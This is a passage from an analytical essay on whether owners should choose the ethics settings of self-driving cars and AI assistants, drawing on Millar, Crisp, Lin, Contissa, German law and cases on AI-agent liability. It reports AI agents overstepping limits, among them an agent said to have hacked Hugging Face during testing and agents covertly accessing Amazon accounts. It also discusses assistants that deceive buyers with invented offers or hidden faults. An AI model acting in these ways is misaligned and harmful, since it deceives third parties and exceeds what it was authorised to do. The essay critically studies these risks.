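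Silence about the gearbox is a harder case still, and the Spec's rules on privacy might favour the seller. Clubic gives the example of a user who has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant and later asks for help writing to colleagues about changing a restaurant booking. The model should mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy. Similarly, an invitation to a friend Leo's birthday party should not mention his recent sobriety. An assistant that treated the gearbox the same way would conceal the fault, although care for those affected points towards telling the buyer. The difference is presumably that the colleagues are no worse off for not knowing about the pregnancy, while the buyer would be worse off for not knowing about the fault, but the assistant would have to recognise this itself.

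### How the form of the control affects what people ask for

The way an owner gives instructions can affect what the owner wants. In 2025 Köbis and colleagues published experiments in Nature on people who delegated tasks to machines. As Ao and Wu summarise them, people requested more dishonest behaviour when they could set a high-level goal or supply training examples than when they had to instruct each action directly. Machines were also substantially more willing than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions.

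To get the bluff by direct instruction, the seller has to think of the lie and type it out. If the seller instead writes "get me as much as you can", the assistant might produce the same lie without the seller ever having considered it. Köbis and colleagues similarly argued in an earlier paper, from 2021, that delegating to an AI lets people benefit from unethical behaviour while keeping their distance from it.

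Ao and Wu's model leaves this effect out. In it, an owner can either choose an action for the AI to carry out or tell the AI their preferences and beliefs and let it choose. The model treats the two as interchangeable because the preferences are still the owner's. That simplification is reasonable for a theory about how preferences spread through a population, but given the experiments, it looks doubtful as a description of how people use assistants. The experiments are about dishonesty, though, which is only part of selfishness. They don't show whether goal-setting also makes people more willing to have an assistant bargain hard with a buyer by honest means.

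The result matters because it is natural to give a language-model assistant a goal, and spelling out each step would defeat the purpose of having one. It also means that the owner is less likely to be refused than before. A friend selling the car as a favour might refuse to lie about the gearbox, whereas a machine is more likely to comply. If so, the maker's rules have to prevent some of the dishonesty that a human agent's reluctance used to prevent. OpenAI's airline example covers this kind of open-ended instruction.

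Another remedy is for the assistant to ask its owner to make the awkward decisions. Cheong and colleagues advise teams that use coding agents to decide which choices an agent must refer to a human. An assistant selling a car could negotiate freely but ask before withholding a known fault. The owner would then have to answer a direct question, such as "Should I tell the buyer about the gearbox?" The findings of Köbis and colleagues suggest that fewer owners would say no than would have let the assistant stay silent without asking, though this is unlikely to stop a determined cheat.

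OpenAI's general approach leaves room for that. The Spec describes a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" as a threat to human agency. The model can raise considerations the user may have missed, such as whether they will regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will decide as their actual decision. In the car sale, the model would remind the owner that the buyer may be furious when the gearbox fails, then leave the choice to the owner wherever the rules permit one.

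### Whether the assistant keeps to its setting

A published rule states how the maker wants the model to behave, but the model may not follow it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, and *SpecEval* found significant gaps between developers' promises and their models' behaviour. CNA also reports that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. A model that pursues a goal single-mindedly can hurt third parties even when nobody has picked a selfish setting.

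An owner who writes "Be honest with buyers" cannot tell from the instruction whether the assistant follows it every time or nine times in ten. For this reason, Cheong and colleagues recommend pairing instructions in configuration files with checks. In the car example, the marketplace could have separate software compare each advert with the owner's list of known faults and hold back any advert that omits one. Such a check is easy to build for the gearbox, but it would be much harder to build one for a hint, in the middle of a long exchange of messages, that other people are interested.

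## The argument that owners should choose, and its limits

The case for letting owners choose rests mainly on autonomy, a person's authority over the decisions that matter to their own life. The most detailed version of this argument, in Millar's (2015) *Technology as Moral Proxy*, starts with Jane, a patient whose implanted defibrillator will try to resuscitate her by shocking her heart if its rhythm fails. Switching the device off has the same effect as a do-not-resuscitate order. Jane can't switch it off herself, but Millar thinks she should be able to, because the decision is about the end of her own life.

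### The car as a moral proxy

When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors turn to a proxy, often a relative, who should report what the patient would want and add nothing. Jane's implant does a similar job, so Millar treats it as a moral proxy, the term Sandberg and Bradshaw-Martin had used for cars. He suggests that a well-designed device might even do better than a relative, whose own feelings can get in the way. His argument about cars has three premises and a conclusion:

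1. A machine whose settings answer a moral question acts as a proxy for whoever chose the settings.
2. A proxy should act for the person whose decision it properly is.
3. In the tunnel case that person is the passenger, because his life is at risk and the maker's is not.
4. So a designer who fixes the answer treats the passenger paternalistically, and should leave the choice to him wherever that is reasonable.

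If Google's engineers program the car to drive on whenever its passenger is not legally at fault, the car acts as Google's proxy. The passenger, whom Millar calls Steve, may believe he ought to risk his life to save a child, in which case the car would act against his conscience. Millar calls Google's decision paternalistic even if Steve agrees with it, because nobody asked him.

The word "paternalistic" gets its force from a comparison with medicine. Until the later twentieth century, doctors commonly made deeply personal decisions for their patients and sometimes lied to them as a matter of principle. The modern standard is informed consent, which requires that the patient understand the decision, make it freely, have a reasonable range of options, and be able to change her mind later. Millar wants designers to meet the same standard. He is suspicious of defaults because an owner who has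 never heard of a setting has not consented to it. He also argues in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* that hard moral cases require the user's input.

The first premise is hard to deny, and it doesn't require the car to have a mind. Somebody's choice determines what happens in the tunnel, whether or not that person thought of it as a moral choice. The argument's problems begin with the third premise.

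### The other person in the tunnel

A reader of the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, commenting on the philosopher Roger Crisp's reply to Millar, objected that if having your life at risk entitles you to decide, the child in the tunnel is as entitled as Steve. The reader thought the medical comparison should involve two patients who need the same donor organ, with the doctors letting one of them decide who gets it. Gogoll and Müller also doubt the analogy with medicine.

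Even if Millar answered that somebody else has to decide because nobody can consult the child, that would be no reason to pick the person with the most to gain from the child's death.

Paternalism means overriding people for their own good. Millar's complaint fits a maker that programs Steve's car to drive on against his wishes, because the maker overrides him to protect him. But a maker that programs the car to swerve does so for the child's sake. Steve may have other grounds to object, such as that nobody may demand his life. The charge of paternalism, though, hardly applies to makers that stop owners from being selfish.

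The arithmetic of the ethical knob leads to the same conclusion. When only the passenger is in danger, x multiplies the risk in both options, so the knob has no effect, just as it has none when only third parties are in danger. A car that must choose between a 10 per cent and a 20 per cent risk to its lone passenger takes the 10 per cent risk at every setting above zero. The knob affects the outcome only when the passenger's interests conflict with somebody else's, so it never affects a choice like Jane's.

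John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), therefore protects the owner much less than it protects the patient. Mill held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. This protects Jane's switch but not a selfish crash setting, which puts other people at risk.

A defender could reply that refusing to die for a stranger isn't the same as harming one. This has some force, since morality rarely requires anyone to accept certain death, and the child did run into the road. But Steve is not a bystander, because his car will kill the child. Another reader of the blog argued that the passenger should bear the risk because he chose to travel in a dangerous machine. The defender's reply also weakens as the risk to the passenger falls, because someone who won't accept a 2 per cent risk to spare a stranger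 from certain death can't really say that others are asking him to be a hero.

### Letting each person live by their own view

A broader argument for choice, independent of the medical analogy, is that people disagree about the tunnel case and nobody has shown who is right, so a liberal society should let each person live by their own view. Gogoll and Müller accept this starting point, even though they favour a mandatory setting.

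The principle works well for religion or diet, where neighbours with opposite views can each live by their own, but two people in the same crash can't do that. If Steve believes in protecting passengers and the pedestrian believes in minimising deaths, the car follows Steve's view, and the pedestrian is killed because of a principle she rejects.

Millar doesn't want to allow every setting. He thinks it would be absurd to let someone use a program that swerves only to avoid males. Crisp asks why people's moral convictions should count only within a certain range, since the limits look arbitrary if there is no right answer. Crisp suggests that the tunnel case has a right answer that we don't know, but that we know enough to rule out the sexist program and can leave the rest to individuals.

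But Crisp then shows that uncertainty may favour one of the remaining options. Some people think that driving on would be unjust killing, while few think it would be wrong for a driver to swerve and give up her own life. Suppose she puts the chance that driving on is wrong at 40 per cent, and the chance that swerving is wrong at 2 per cent. If she wants to avoid doing wrong, she should swerve. Crisp concludes that, other things equal, cars should kill their users rather than innocent people in the road. (He is less sure about someone who steps out on purpose to make the car swerve.)

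The first comment under the post points to a gap in this argument. People approve of the driver who swerves because she gives up her life voluntarily, and few would approve of forcing her to. Someone who also puts the chance that such force is wrong at 40 per cent would see no advantage in a mandatory swerve. Crisp's reasoning gives an owner a good reason to choose an altruistic setting, but gives a government much less reason to impose one.

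Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, objected to the state imposing such a rule. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the commission's warning that people in life-or-death situations would "no longer be autonomous but heteronomous", meaning subject to somebody else's law. In the commission's view, the state would be acting paternalistically by prescribing a "correct" ethical course.

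This is a serious worry about governments, but it doesn't show that owners should choose. The pedestrian is also heteronomous under a personal setting, because a stranger's preference decides whether she lives. Under a mandatory setting, she and Steve are at least subject to the same rule, and both can vote for the people who write it. Bracanović points out that a rule can be wrong even if people voted for it, but the same is true of a setting an owner chose.

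The Commission itself did not recommend an adjustable ethics setting. Its report says that nobody may offset human lives against each other, which rules out a mandatory setting that sacrifices one person to save several. It is hard to see how an owner's setting that also weighs lives, but in the owner's favour, could be acceptable. The Commission's vocabulary comes from Kant, and it fits selfish settings badly. Bracanović, who rejects ethics settings of every kind, notes that for a Kantian, acting from selfish motives is the opposite of moral behaviour. Kant's autonomy is the capacity to follow a moral law that one gives oneself, which is very different from getting the car one prefers.

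An owner who objects to any built-in rule may also be able to avoid it by driving the car themselves. Christoph Lütge, a member of the Commission, explains in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* why nobody should have to give up control of their car. As long as people may still drive themselves, a mandatory setting applies only to those who choose to ride in a self-driving car.

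Being driven can increase a person's autonomy. Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, finds two ideas in the definition of autonomy that a group of European experts adopted in 2020: control over driving decisions, and freedom to pursue a good life, for which people need to get around. Fossa shows that the two can conflict. Cars that share the driving with a human preserve more control, but someone whose disability rules out driving gains most from a car that does all of it. Even if its ethics setting is fixed, that car gives them far more freedom than they lose by being unable to change the setting.

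### Resilience and the responsibility gap

*Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja, 2020) offers two further arguments, which treat crashes as failures of a larger system. Engineers try to prevent failures, but some will happen anyway, so a system also needs a plan for what to protect when they do. A region preparing for bushfires, for example, has to decide whether to protect human lives, rare species or power stations first. The paper defines a resilient system as one that protects its core values when parts of it fail.

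Any ethics setting, even a mandatory one, can help with this because it replaces an unpredictable algorithm with a human decision. Soltanzadeh and colleagues think that adjustable settings also protect at least one of society's core values, autonomy, no matter which settings users choose.

That last step isn't enough to show that owners should choose. The same article lists fairness and fewer road deaths among the values that a road system might protect, and a system in which every owner picks x = 0.99 would protect autonomy at the expense of the others. It isn't even clear that such a system would increase autonomy overall. Soltanzadeh and colleagues say that losing the chance to make decisions that affect our lives compromises our autonomy, and a car's setting affects the life of every pedestrian it passes, though only the owner chooses it.

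Soltanzadeh and colleagues concede most of this in a footnote. They believe that makers' and regulators' duty to protect others from harm outweighs their duty to respect users' autonomy, and they use this to exclude racist and sexist settings. The reasoning seems to cover very selfish settings too, since a pedestrian killed because of a selfish preference is harmed as much as one killed because of a racist one. Their comparison with compulsory seat belts supports a floor more strongly than they suggest. A society that accepts belt laws already tolerates some paternalism, since belts mainly protect the wearer, whereas a floor protects other people and doesn't need a paternalistic justification.

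Their second argument is that adjustable settings would help avoid responsibility gaps, in which somebody could have prevented a serious harm but no one can fairly be blamed for it. Soltanzadeh and colleagues imagine a society that reasonably decides not to require lightning rods, because storms are rare there and rods are expensive. Lightning then kills people in an unprotected building. A rod would have saved them, but neither the builder nor the lawmakers did anything wrong. Self-driving cars could cause many such deaths if the law doesn't require programmers to think about moral consequences and users have no control. With adjustable settings, the maker is responsible for providing them and the user for choosing among them.

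*Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, a book chapter from 2015, describes a crash that illustrates a real problem. A car is waiting while children cross in front of it, and a pickup truck is about to hit it from behind. The car turns out of the way, as it is programmed to do in such cases. The truck goes through the gap and kills two children, and the passenger avoids whiplash. Hardly any owner would choose that, but the car did it because nobody had weighed the outcomes. If whiplash counts as a thousandth of a death and the truck is certain to kill both children, a car that weighed the outcomes would move only with α below 0.0005, or x above about 0.9995.

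But the gap closes as long as somebody makes the decision openly. A regulator who sets one rule for all cars can answer for it as well as an owner can, and probably better, since the regulator has to explain the rule in public. The owner is also only partly responsible. If a sensor mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the car may drive on whatever value of x the owner chose.

### Discrimination, burden and complicity

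Lin's case against adjustable settings begins with the preferences customers might ask a maker to allow, such as favouring helmeted motorcyclists over unhelmeted ones, children over the elderly, rich people over poor people, or Christians over Muslims. Lin argues that a setting that protects one kind of person in effect targets another.

One reply is that the ethical knob has no such positions, and that a regulator could forbid finer settings. Lin answers that many people also find it offensive to assume that your own life matters more than those of five, twenty or a hundred strangers. He asks whether self-love is so different from indifference or hatred towards others.

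Everyone can have the same permission to favour themselves, so a pedestrian can accept that a car's owner prefers his own life because she prefers hers. A permission to value Christians above Muslims can't be defended this way. But the argument supports only a moderate preference for oneself. The pedestrian has no reason to accept a rule under which a 2 per cent risk to the owner outweighs her certain death, unless she expects to be in such cars much more often than in front of them.

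The second objection is that choosing a setting burdens users. Lin says that a customer would need soul-searching and philosophical study to decide which ethical code they could live with. Millar's standard of informed consent makes this harder, because an owner who selects x = 0.95 would have to understand that the car will not expose its passenger to a 6 per cent risk even to save a stranger from certain death. Soltanzadeh and colleagues would ideally let users readjust the setting for each trip, which gives them more chances to make a mistake.

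Medicine has the same problem, and doctors respond by explaining the decision better while leaving it with the patient. A car dealer could likewise ask customers what risk they would accept to save a life and turn the answer into a number. But the dealer wants to sell a car and has none of a doctor's duties to a patient. A patient can also make a bad decision without harming anyone else, which is rarely true of an owner choosing an ethics setting.

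Lin's third objection is that the maker stays involved, because a customer can choose a lethal preference only if a company has written the algorithm and offered the option. The customer also becomes more culpable, because an owner who picks a selfish setting foresees that others will die instead. Lin writes that any resulting injury "may be premeditated if it's foreseen". Settings can therefore leave both the maker and the owner to blame, when the maker expected them to settle responsibility and leave neither at fault.

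### Where the argument still works

The argument from autonomy is strongest when owners want to give more than anyone could demand of them. If Steve is alone in the car and would rather die than kill a child, a maker that refuses to let him choose this is overriding him for his own good, which Mill's principle opposes. An upper limit on altruism would need some other justification, for instance that people tend to choose noble settings without meaning them.

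Passengers complicate this, because an owner can choose self-sacrifice without endangering someone else in the car only when travelling alone. Suppose Steve sets his car to value his own life at a quarter of anybody else's, and his daughter is with him. Swerving would give each of them a 50 per cent chance of dying, and going straight would have a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. An impartial car compares 1.0 expected deaths with 0.9 and goes straight. Steve's car scores swerving at 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.625, so it swerves. His setting puts his daughter at a 50 per cent risk of death and raises the expected number of deaths from 0.9 to 1.0.

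Most people think that a mother may save her own child before a stranger's, and would find it odd if she were impartial. According to Crisp, Millar worries that imposed programs would alienate users from their moral convictions, and few convictions go deeper than this one. But choosing which of two drowning children to rescue is different from pushing one off a raft to make room for the other, and a car that hits a pedestrian is somewhere between the two. The pedestrian may also be somebody's child. Giving strangers' lives a moderate weight seems defensible. If a stranger's life counted half as much as the child's (α = 0.5), the car would accept up to a 50 per cent risk to the child on board to save a stranger from certain death, which is already a lot to ask of a parent.

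The argument also works when the owner's choice has little effect on others. Soltanzadeh and colleagues mention settings that slow the car to let another vehicle join a busy road, stop it for an animal, or choose between a quick route and a cleaner one. Millar calls these low-stakes settings. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, examines route planning and finds good reasons to let users set their own criteria. Someone may want to avoid roads where personal data is collected, or a neighbourhood that feels unsafe, except on the way to hospital. Designers could not know all these preferences, and other people have little reason to care about them.

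In another comment under Crisp's post, a reader imagines carmakers finding that driving at 80 per cent of the speed limit would prevent almost all remaining collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, but make journeys take 25 per cent longer. An override button would seem like a matter of convenience on any single trip, but the small risks would add up to deaths across a whole country.

Soltanzadeh and colleagues also discuss autonomous weapons, which would have to obey the law but could be set to use more restraint than it requires. The law of armed conflict often lets soldiers use lethal force against enemy fighters as a first resort. An army that thinks it wrong to kill someone it could safely capture could program its weapons to follow that stricter rule. Adjustable settings are easiest to defend when they let people do better than the rules require.

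### Assistants

An AI assistant handles many more decisions that belong to its owner than a car does. Choosing how much risk to take with one's savings, or whether to tell an employer about an illness, is closer to Jane's switch than to the tunnel. An assistant that quietly replaced its owner's answer with a more prudent one would be paternalistic in Millar's sense. Likewise, if the owner wants to pay a struggling seller more than the asking price, the assistant can check that this is intended and should then do it.

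Bargaining differs from crashing because the other side has agreed to take part. A buyer who haggles with an assistant expects it to push for a high price and can walk away, so it doesn't wrong her by giving no weight to what a higher price costs her. Mill similarly thought that people who lose out to a competitor have no claim to protection unless the competitor used fraud, treachery or force. An impartial assistant would serve most owners badly here, and a maker that imposed impartiality would be interfering without protecting anyone from harm.

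Owners can't justify deceit by appealing to their right to make their own decisions, because deceit undermines the same right in other people. A buyer who raises her bid because of an invented rival is deciding based on false information, which the rules of informed consent exist to prevent.

| What the owner asks for | Who bears the cost | Support from autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Pay more than the asking price | The owner | Full |
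| Get the lowest price by honest haggling | A seller who can refuse | Strong |
| Invent a rival offer | A buyer who decides on false information | None |
| Hold three restaurant tables and cancel two late | The restaurant and other diners, who never agreed to it | Weak |

The restaurant case is harder to judge than the lie, because nobody has deceived anyone outright and the harm is slight. But the diners who couldn't get a table aren't bargaining with the owner, and they had no chance to refuse. Staying silent about a worn gearbox is also hard to judge. A buyer who can have the car inspected has some protection, and how much a seller should disclose depends on the market. But if she asks directly about the gearbox, a false answer is clearly deceit.

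Choosing ethics settings is less of a burden for the owner of an AI assistant than for the owner of a car. Assistant owners don't have to imagine their own death, and they already know what it means to bargain hard or be honest with a buyer. They can also correct the assistant after a bad week, whereas in the tunnel case a correction would come too late for the passenger.

Owners can also object when makers restrict or steer an assistant for reasons unrelated to protecting third parties. Fossa points out that a self-driving car might take its passenger past shops that have paid for the exposure, and that doing so without clear consent would violate the passenger's independence. An assistant that books hotels could similarly favor those that pay its maker. Protecting others can justify a minimum setting that the owner dislikes, but it can't justify this kind of steering, because only the maker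 and the hotel gain from it.

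## Who is liable for a selfish setting

Lin warned that an adjustable setting could leave both the owner and the maker to blame for a death. Contissa and colleagues worked out when a court might agree. For the three crashes they had used to explain the knob, they asked how the law would treat a human driver, a maker who had fixed the car's response in advance, and an owner who had chosen it with the knob.

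### Three cars in the same three crashes

In the crash with the passer-by, a human driver who did nothing to create the danger can stay on course and rely on the difference between killing and letting die. If swerving would kill him rather than the passer-by, he can plead necessity. Legal systems define this defence differently, but Contissa and colleagues find two common requirements. The offender must face a present danger of serious bodily harm that he did not voluntarily cause and cannot otherwise avoid, and his act must be proportionate to that danger. They think the defence covers a driver who saves himself even if several pedestrians die.

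A necessity defence needn't imply that the killing was right. Kant discussed a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save his own life, and argued that no criminal law could deter him, because he would fear certain drowning now more than possible execution later.

A programmer isn't in danger, and lawyers disagree about whether the necessity defense covers someone who kills one stranger to save another. The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, whom Contissa and colleagues cite, argues that the law generally does not allow this, and he therefore rejects cars that sacrifice one person to save several. Where courts take his view, the maker may have no lawful program for the tunnel case, since driving on and swerving would both be arbitrary choices between two lives. Contissa and colleagues think that no jurisdiction would accept a program that drives on and kills several people to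 save one passenger.

The table shows what defence each person has if the car stays on course.

| Who dies, and who would have died if the car had swerved | Human driver | Maker who programmed the car | Owner who set the knob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians instead of one passer-by | Letting die is not killing | Doubtful | None |
| One pedestrian instead of the person in the car | Necessity | Necessity, but only where it covers rescuing strangers | Necessity may apply |
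| Several pedestrians instead of the person in the car | Necessity | None | Necessity may apply |

An adjustable ethics setting gives the decision back to the car's user, whose own life is at risk, so necessity may excuse him where it wouldn't excuse the maker. But he chooses before the accident, so he can't claim that he merely let events take their course. His legal position is therefore better than the maker's but worse than a driver's.

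In the crash with several pedestrians and one passenger, a maker that programs the car to drive on has no defence, but an owner who gets the same result from a knob the maker supplied may escape punishment. Contissa and colleagues are probably right to expect this shift of responsibility to make self-driving cars easier to bring to market, but the pedestrians are in the same danger whoever chose the setting.

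### An excuse chosen in advance

The weak point is the requirement of a *present* danger. An owner sets the knob at home, perhaps months before the crash, when nothing threatens him. Contissa and colleagues answer that the passenger's life is directly at stake in the crash and that he anticipated this when he chose. But they also rely on his having chosen in advance to deny him the defence that he merely let people die. The danger wasn't present if he made the decision at home, and staying on course looks like an omission again if he made it during the crash.

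A defender of selfish settings could point to devices that protect a house against burglars. The householder installs them in advance, but they act only during a break-in, when the danger is present. That seems a reasonable answer on timing, though courts have dealt harshly with householders whose traps do far more harm than the burglary would have done.

Kant's explanation raises a further problem, because the threat of prison may mean nothing to a drowning man but can influence someone who is calmly choosing a setting. Germany's Ethics Commission raised a related doubt in 2017. It said that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably, and that courts make such judgments in retrospect, based on the special circumstances. The Commission thought that programmers could not readily turn these judgments into general rules. A knob would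 do something close to that by excusing the owner before anything has happened.

The defence also depends on who is in the car. Suppose an owner sets x = 0.95 and sends the car to pick up a colleague. On the way back, it kills a pedestrian to protect the colleague. The owner was in no danger and chose between two other people's lives, as a carmaker would. Contissa and colleagues mention protecting relatives alongside self-preservation, so his defence might be stronger if the passenger were his daughter.

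### When the passenger's risk is small

Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would excuse the most selfish passengers in their examples, the one with x = 0.95 and the one who values her life 99 times as much as a stranger's. If the knob lets an owner pick a setting that leads to an illegal act, they consider the maker liable too, for designing it that way. This gives makers a reason to limit the knob's range. Necessity excludes only criminal liability, so the owner may still have to compensate the victim's family. The owner may also pay more for insurance.

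A limit on x would not match the law of necessity very well, however. A car at x = 0.95 drives on in both of these cases:

- Ten pedestrians will die unless the car swerves, and swerving will certainly kill the passenger.
- One pedestrian will die unless the car swerves, and swerving has a 10 per cent chance of killing the passenger.

The ratio of expected deaths is ten to one in both cases, so any setting of the knob treats them alike. According to Contissa and colleagues, however, necessity could excuse someone who faces certain death, but probably not someone who faces a 10 per cent risk. Lowering the limit to x = 0.9 makes the car swerve in the second case, but also makes it sacrifice its passenger in the first, which criminal law would not require of a driver. To follow the law, a maker would need a separate rule for how large the passenger's own risk must be before the car may put the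 passenger first.

### Germany's rule

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, in force since July 2021, allows cars to drive themselves without a human driver in approved operating areas. The bill was the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which the federal government published with an official commentary. It requires each car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

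1. Its design aims at avoiding and reducing harm.
2. If some harm is unavoidable, it takes into account the importance of what is at stake, and human life comes first.
3. If it must endanger one human life or another, it does not weigh them by personal characteristics.

The commentary's examples of personal characteristics are age, sex, and physical or mental condition. Being the passenger isn't obviously one of them, so the Act alone might allow a selfish setting. A later decree closes this gap. Under its current text on Verkehrslexikon, a German reference site on traffic law, a car that must endanger either its occupants' lives or other people's may not put its occupants' protection ahead of other people's. Read literally, this rules out every knob position above x = 0.5. The European Union applied the same principle to fully automated vehicles in a 2022 regulation, so the 99-to-1 passenger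 couldn't lawfully use her setting in a driverless car that the EU has approved.

The decree doesn't clearly require the passenger to die either. It requires the car to avoid collisions by emergency braking, or by swerving if that endangers nobody, including the people on board. In the tunnel case, a car that brakes hard and stays in its lane may well comply, as long as its software doesn't do this to favour the passenger. The legality of settings below x = 0.5 is also uncertain. The rule on ranking doesn't forbid them, but elsewhere the decree gives occupants' safety the same top priority as everybody else's.

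The Act also leaves open whether a car may kill one person to save five. The Ethics Commission had rejected offsetting lives against each other, but the Act contains no general ban on it. The German government said that rules on dilemmas must respect human dignity and the right to life, and that rules settling individual cases in advance would be incomplete. It preferred an abstract framework for programmers. German carmakers therefore still have some discretion over a question that Contissa and colleagues would partly leave to the owner.

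There may not be many private owners to make this choice. When the government estimated the costs, it assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of these vehicles (the people or firms that run them) in the foreseeable future. Its main example was a driverless shuttle bus. The decree requires keepers to carry out an extended check every day before the vehicle starts work and a full inspection every 90 days, which few families would do. If a bus company chose a selfish setting, its managers would be deciding for strangers and could not plead necessity on their own behalf.

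The Act does require one kind of setting that the keeper can adjust, for privacy. Makers must build it into the software and explain it in plain language. So legislators were willing to require makers to offer a choice, but not one about crashes.

In Germany, a car's keeper generally has to pay for injuries the car causes even if nobody was at fault, so a selfish setting would affect criminal liability much more than compensation.

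### Great Britain and the United Nations

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety standard for self-driving cars at or above that of careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles. The Act itself has no rule for choosing between a passenger and a pedestrian. It protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, and makes an authorised company responsible instead. If the car had an ethical knob, someone who had chosen to put pedestrians at greater risk might therefore be immune when one of them died. Ministers would probably have to forbid such settings, or amend the scheme before anyone could sell a car with one.

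In 2018, a road safety forum at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted a resolution on highly automated cars. The German government interprets it to mean that driverless cars are compatible with the international road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 if a person inside or outside the vehicle can switch the system off. This condition does not cover how the car should weigh its passenger's life against anyone else's.

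### Owners of AI assistants

The law on assistants is much less settled. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026) called the question "wide open" for harm to consumers. The closest rulings and bills deal with hacking or with what AI companies publish, and don't establish whether an owner is liable when an assistant harms a stranger by following a selfish instruction.

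In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. If a seller's assistant told a buyer about a rival offer that doesn't exist, the seller could hardly argue that the buyer shouldn't have trusted a machine. Because the assistant speaks for the seller, the court's reasoning seems to support holding the seller liable at least as much as the assistant's maker.

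On 5 August 2026, a US appeals court considered a case about AI agents that act for their users. Amazon had complained that the AI company Perplexity's agents covertly accessed Amazon customers' private accounts. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that the judges thought Amazon unlikely to succeed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Amazon's claim was against Perplexity, so the case gives little guidance on what users might owe to anyone they harmed.

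US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill called the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that it could make both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them civilly and criminally liable when agents hack something. The bill presumably wouldn't cover a lie about a used car. The law firm also points out that one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term can decide whether the provider or the customer pays, but an injured stranger never agreed to it, so it shouldn't stop her from suing the provider.

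Until legislators or judges go further, ordinary law is the starting point. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on a discussion in Washington where experts suggested negligence and product liability. In a negligence claim, the injured person must generally show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury the law recognises. The panel thought liability may be harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong. This makes sense if the defendant is the company that built the agent, but the user's own position looks worse. A seller who tells a human broker to invent a rival bidder risks a claim for fraud, and it is hard to see why using software instead should protect him.

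The case is harder when the seller writes only "get me as much as you can" and his assistant makes up the bidder. Fraud usually requires that the seller knew about the lie or was reckless about it, so the buyer might have to argue that the seller was negligent to give such an open instruction without any checks. Her case would improve as people learn how assistants behave. The Indian Express makes a similar point about hacking, saying that more incidents would make it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) notes that leaders of AI companies now admit that even the best safeguards may not stop agents from doing things their users never authorised. These admissions are awkward for the companies, but they also give owners warning of the risk.

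Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a way to divide responsibility in such cases. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes the five layers of human choice he would examine: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and the care taken after deployment. In the car sale, the company may have trained the assistant on ratings from owners alone, a marketplace may have let it send messages without checks, and the seller may have told it to get the highest price. The company may then have ignored complaints from buyers. Hilbert's approach would let a court consider all of these choices, and the seller could not avoid blame just by pointing to the company. However, no court has to follow his proposal.

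Even a clear rule of this kind would cover only part of what a selfish assistant does. People can sue over deceit and careless damage, but usually not over a lack of consideration. If an assistant books tables at three restaurants and cancels two at the last minute, its owner owes a cancellation fee at most, and the diners who couldn't get a table have no claim against anyone.

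## Why separately chosen settings can leave everyone worse off

If the law lets owners choose a selfish setting, each owner has a reason to choose it, and all of them may end up in more danger than if nobody had. For cars, Gogoll and Müller make the main version of this argument in *Autonomous cars*.

### From free choice to more deaths

Gogoll and Müller begin with the liberal argument for personal settings, that neither governments nor carmakers have the moral authority to decide for everyone. They then ask what would happen on the roads if each person chose. In traffic, one person's choice changes other people's risk, similar situations recur, and anyone may be in the car whose setting applies or in its path.

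In one example, three people travel in two cars, two together and one alone, and each person is equally likely to be the one alone. A crash will kill everyone in one of the cars, and each car is equally likely to be the one that chooses which. If both cars have selfish settings, one person dies when the shared car chooses and two die when the other car does, an average of 1.5 deaths. If both cars minimise harm, one person dies. Each person's chance of dying in such a crash is therefore a half with selfish settings and a third with harm-minimising ones.

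Gogoll and Müller consider a road user, Johanna, who in effect plays a game against everyone else in traffic. They argue that even if she believes all the others have set their cars to minimise harm, she has a strong reason to set hers to value her own life above everyone else's.

In the three-person example, a car carrying two people protects them on either setting, so Johanna's setting matters only when she is alone and her car has to choose. This happens in one such crash out of six. If the other two people minimise harm, switching to a selfish setting cuts her chance of dying from a third to a sixth. If they are selfish, it cuts her chance from two-thirds to a half. The selfish setting is therefore better for her whatever the others choose. The others can reason the same way, but if all three choose it, each has a half chance of dying, compared with a third if all three minimise harm.

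Some owners would still rather minimise harm. Gogoll and Müller expect these owners to realise eventually that selfish owners are taking advantage of them, and then to switch too. The result, in a passage that Bracanović quotes, would be "a world in which nobody is ready to sacrifice themselves for the greater number", with more traffic deaths. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019), a review of ways to make connected devices behave ethically, restates the conclusion more cautiously, saying only that individually chosen selfish settings might leave society worse off.

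### The risk to each owner

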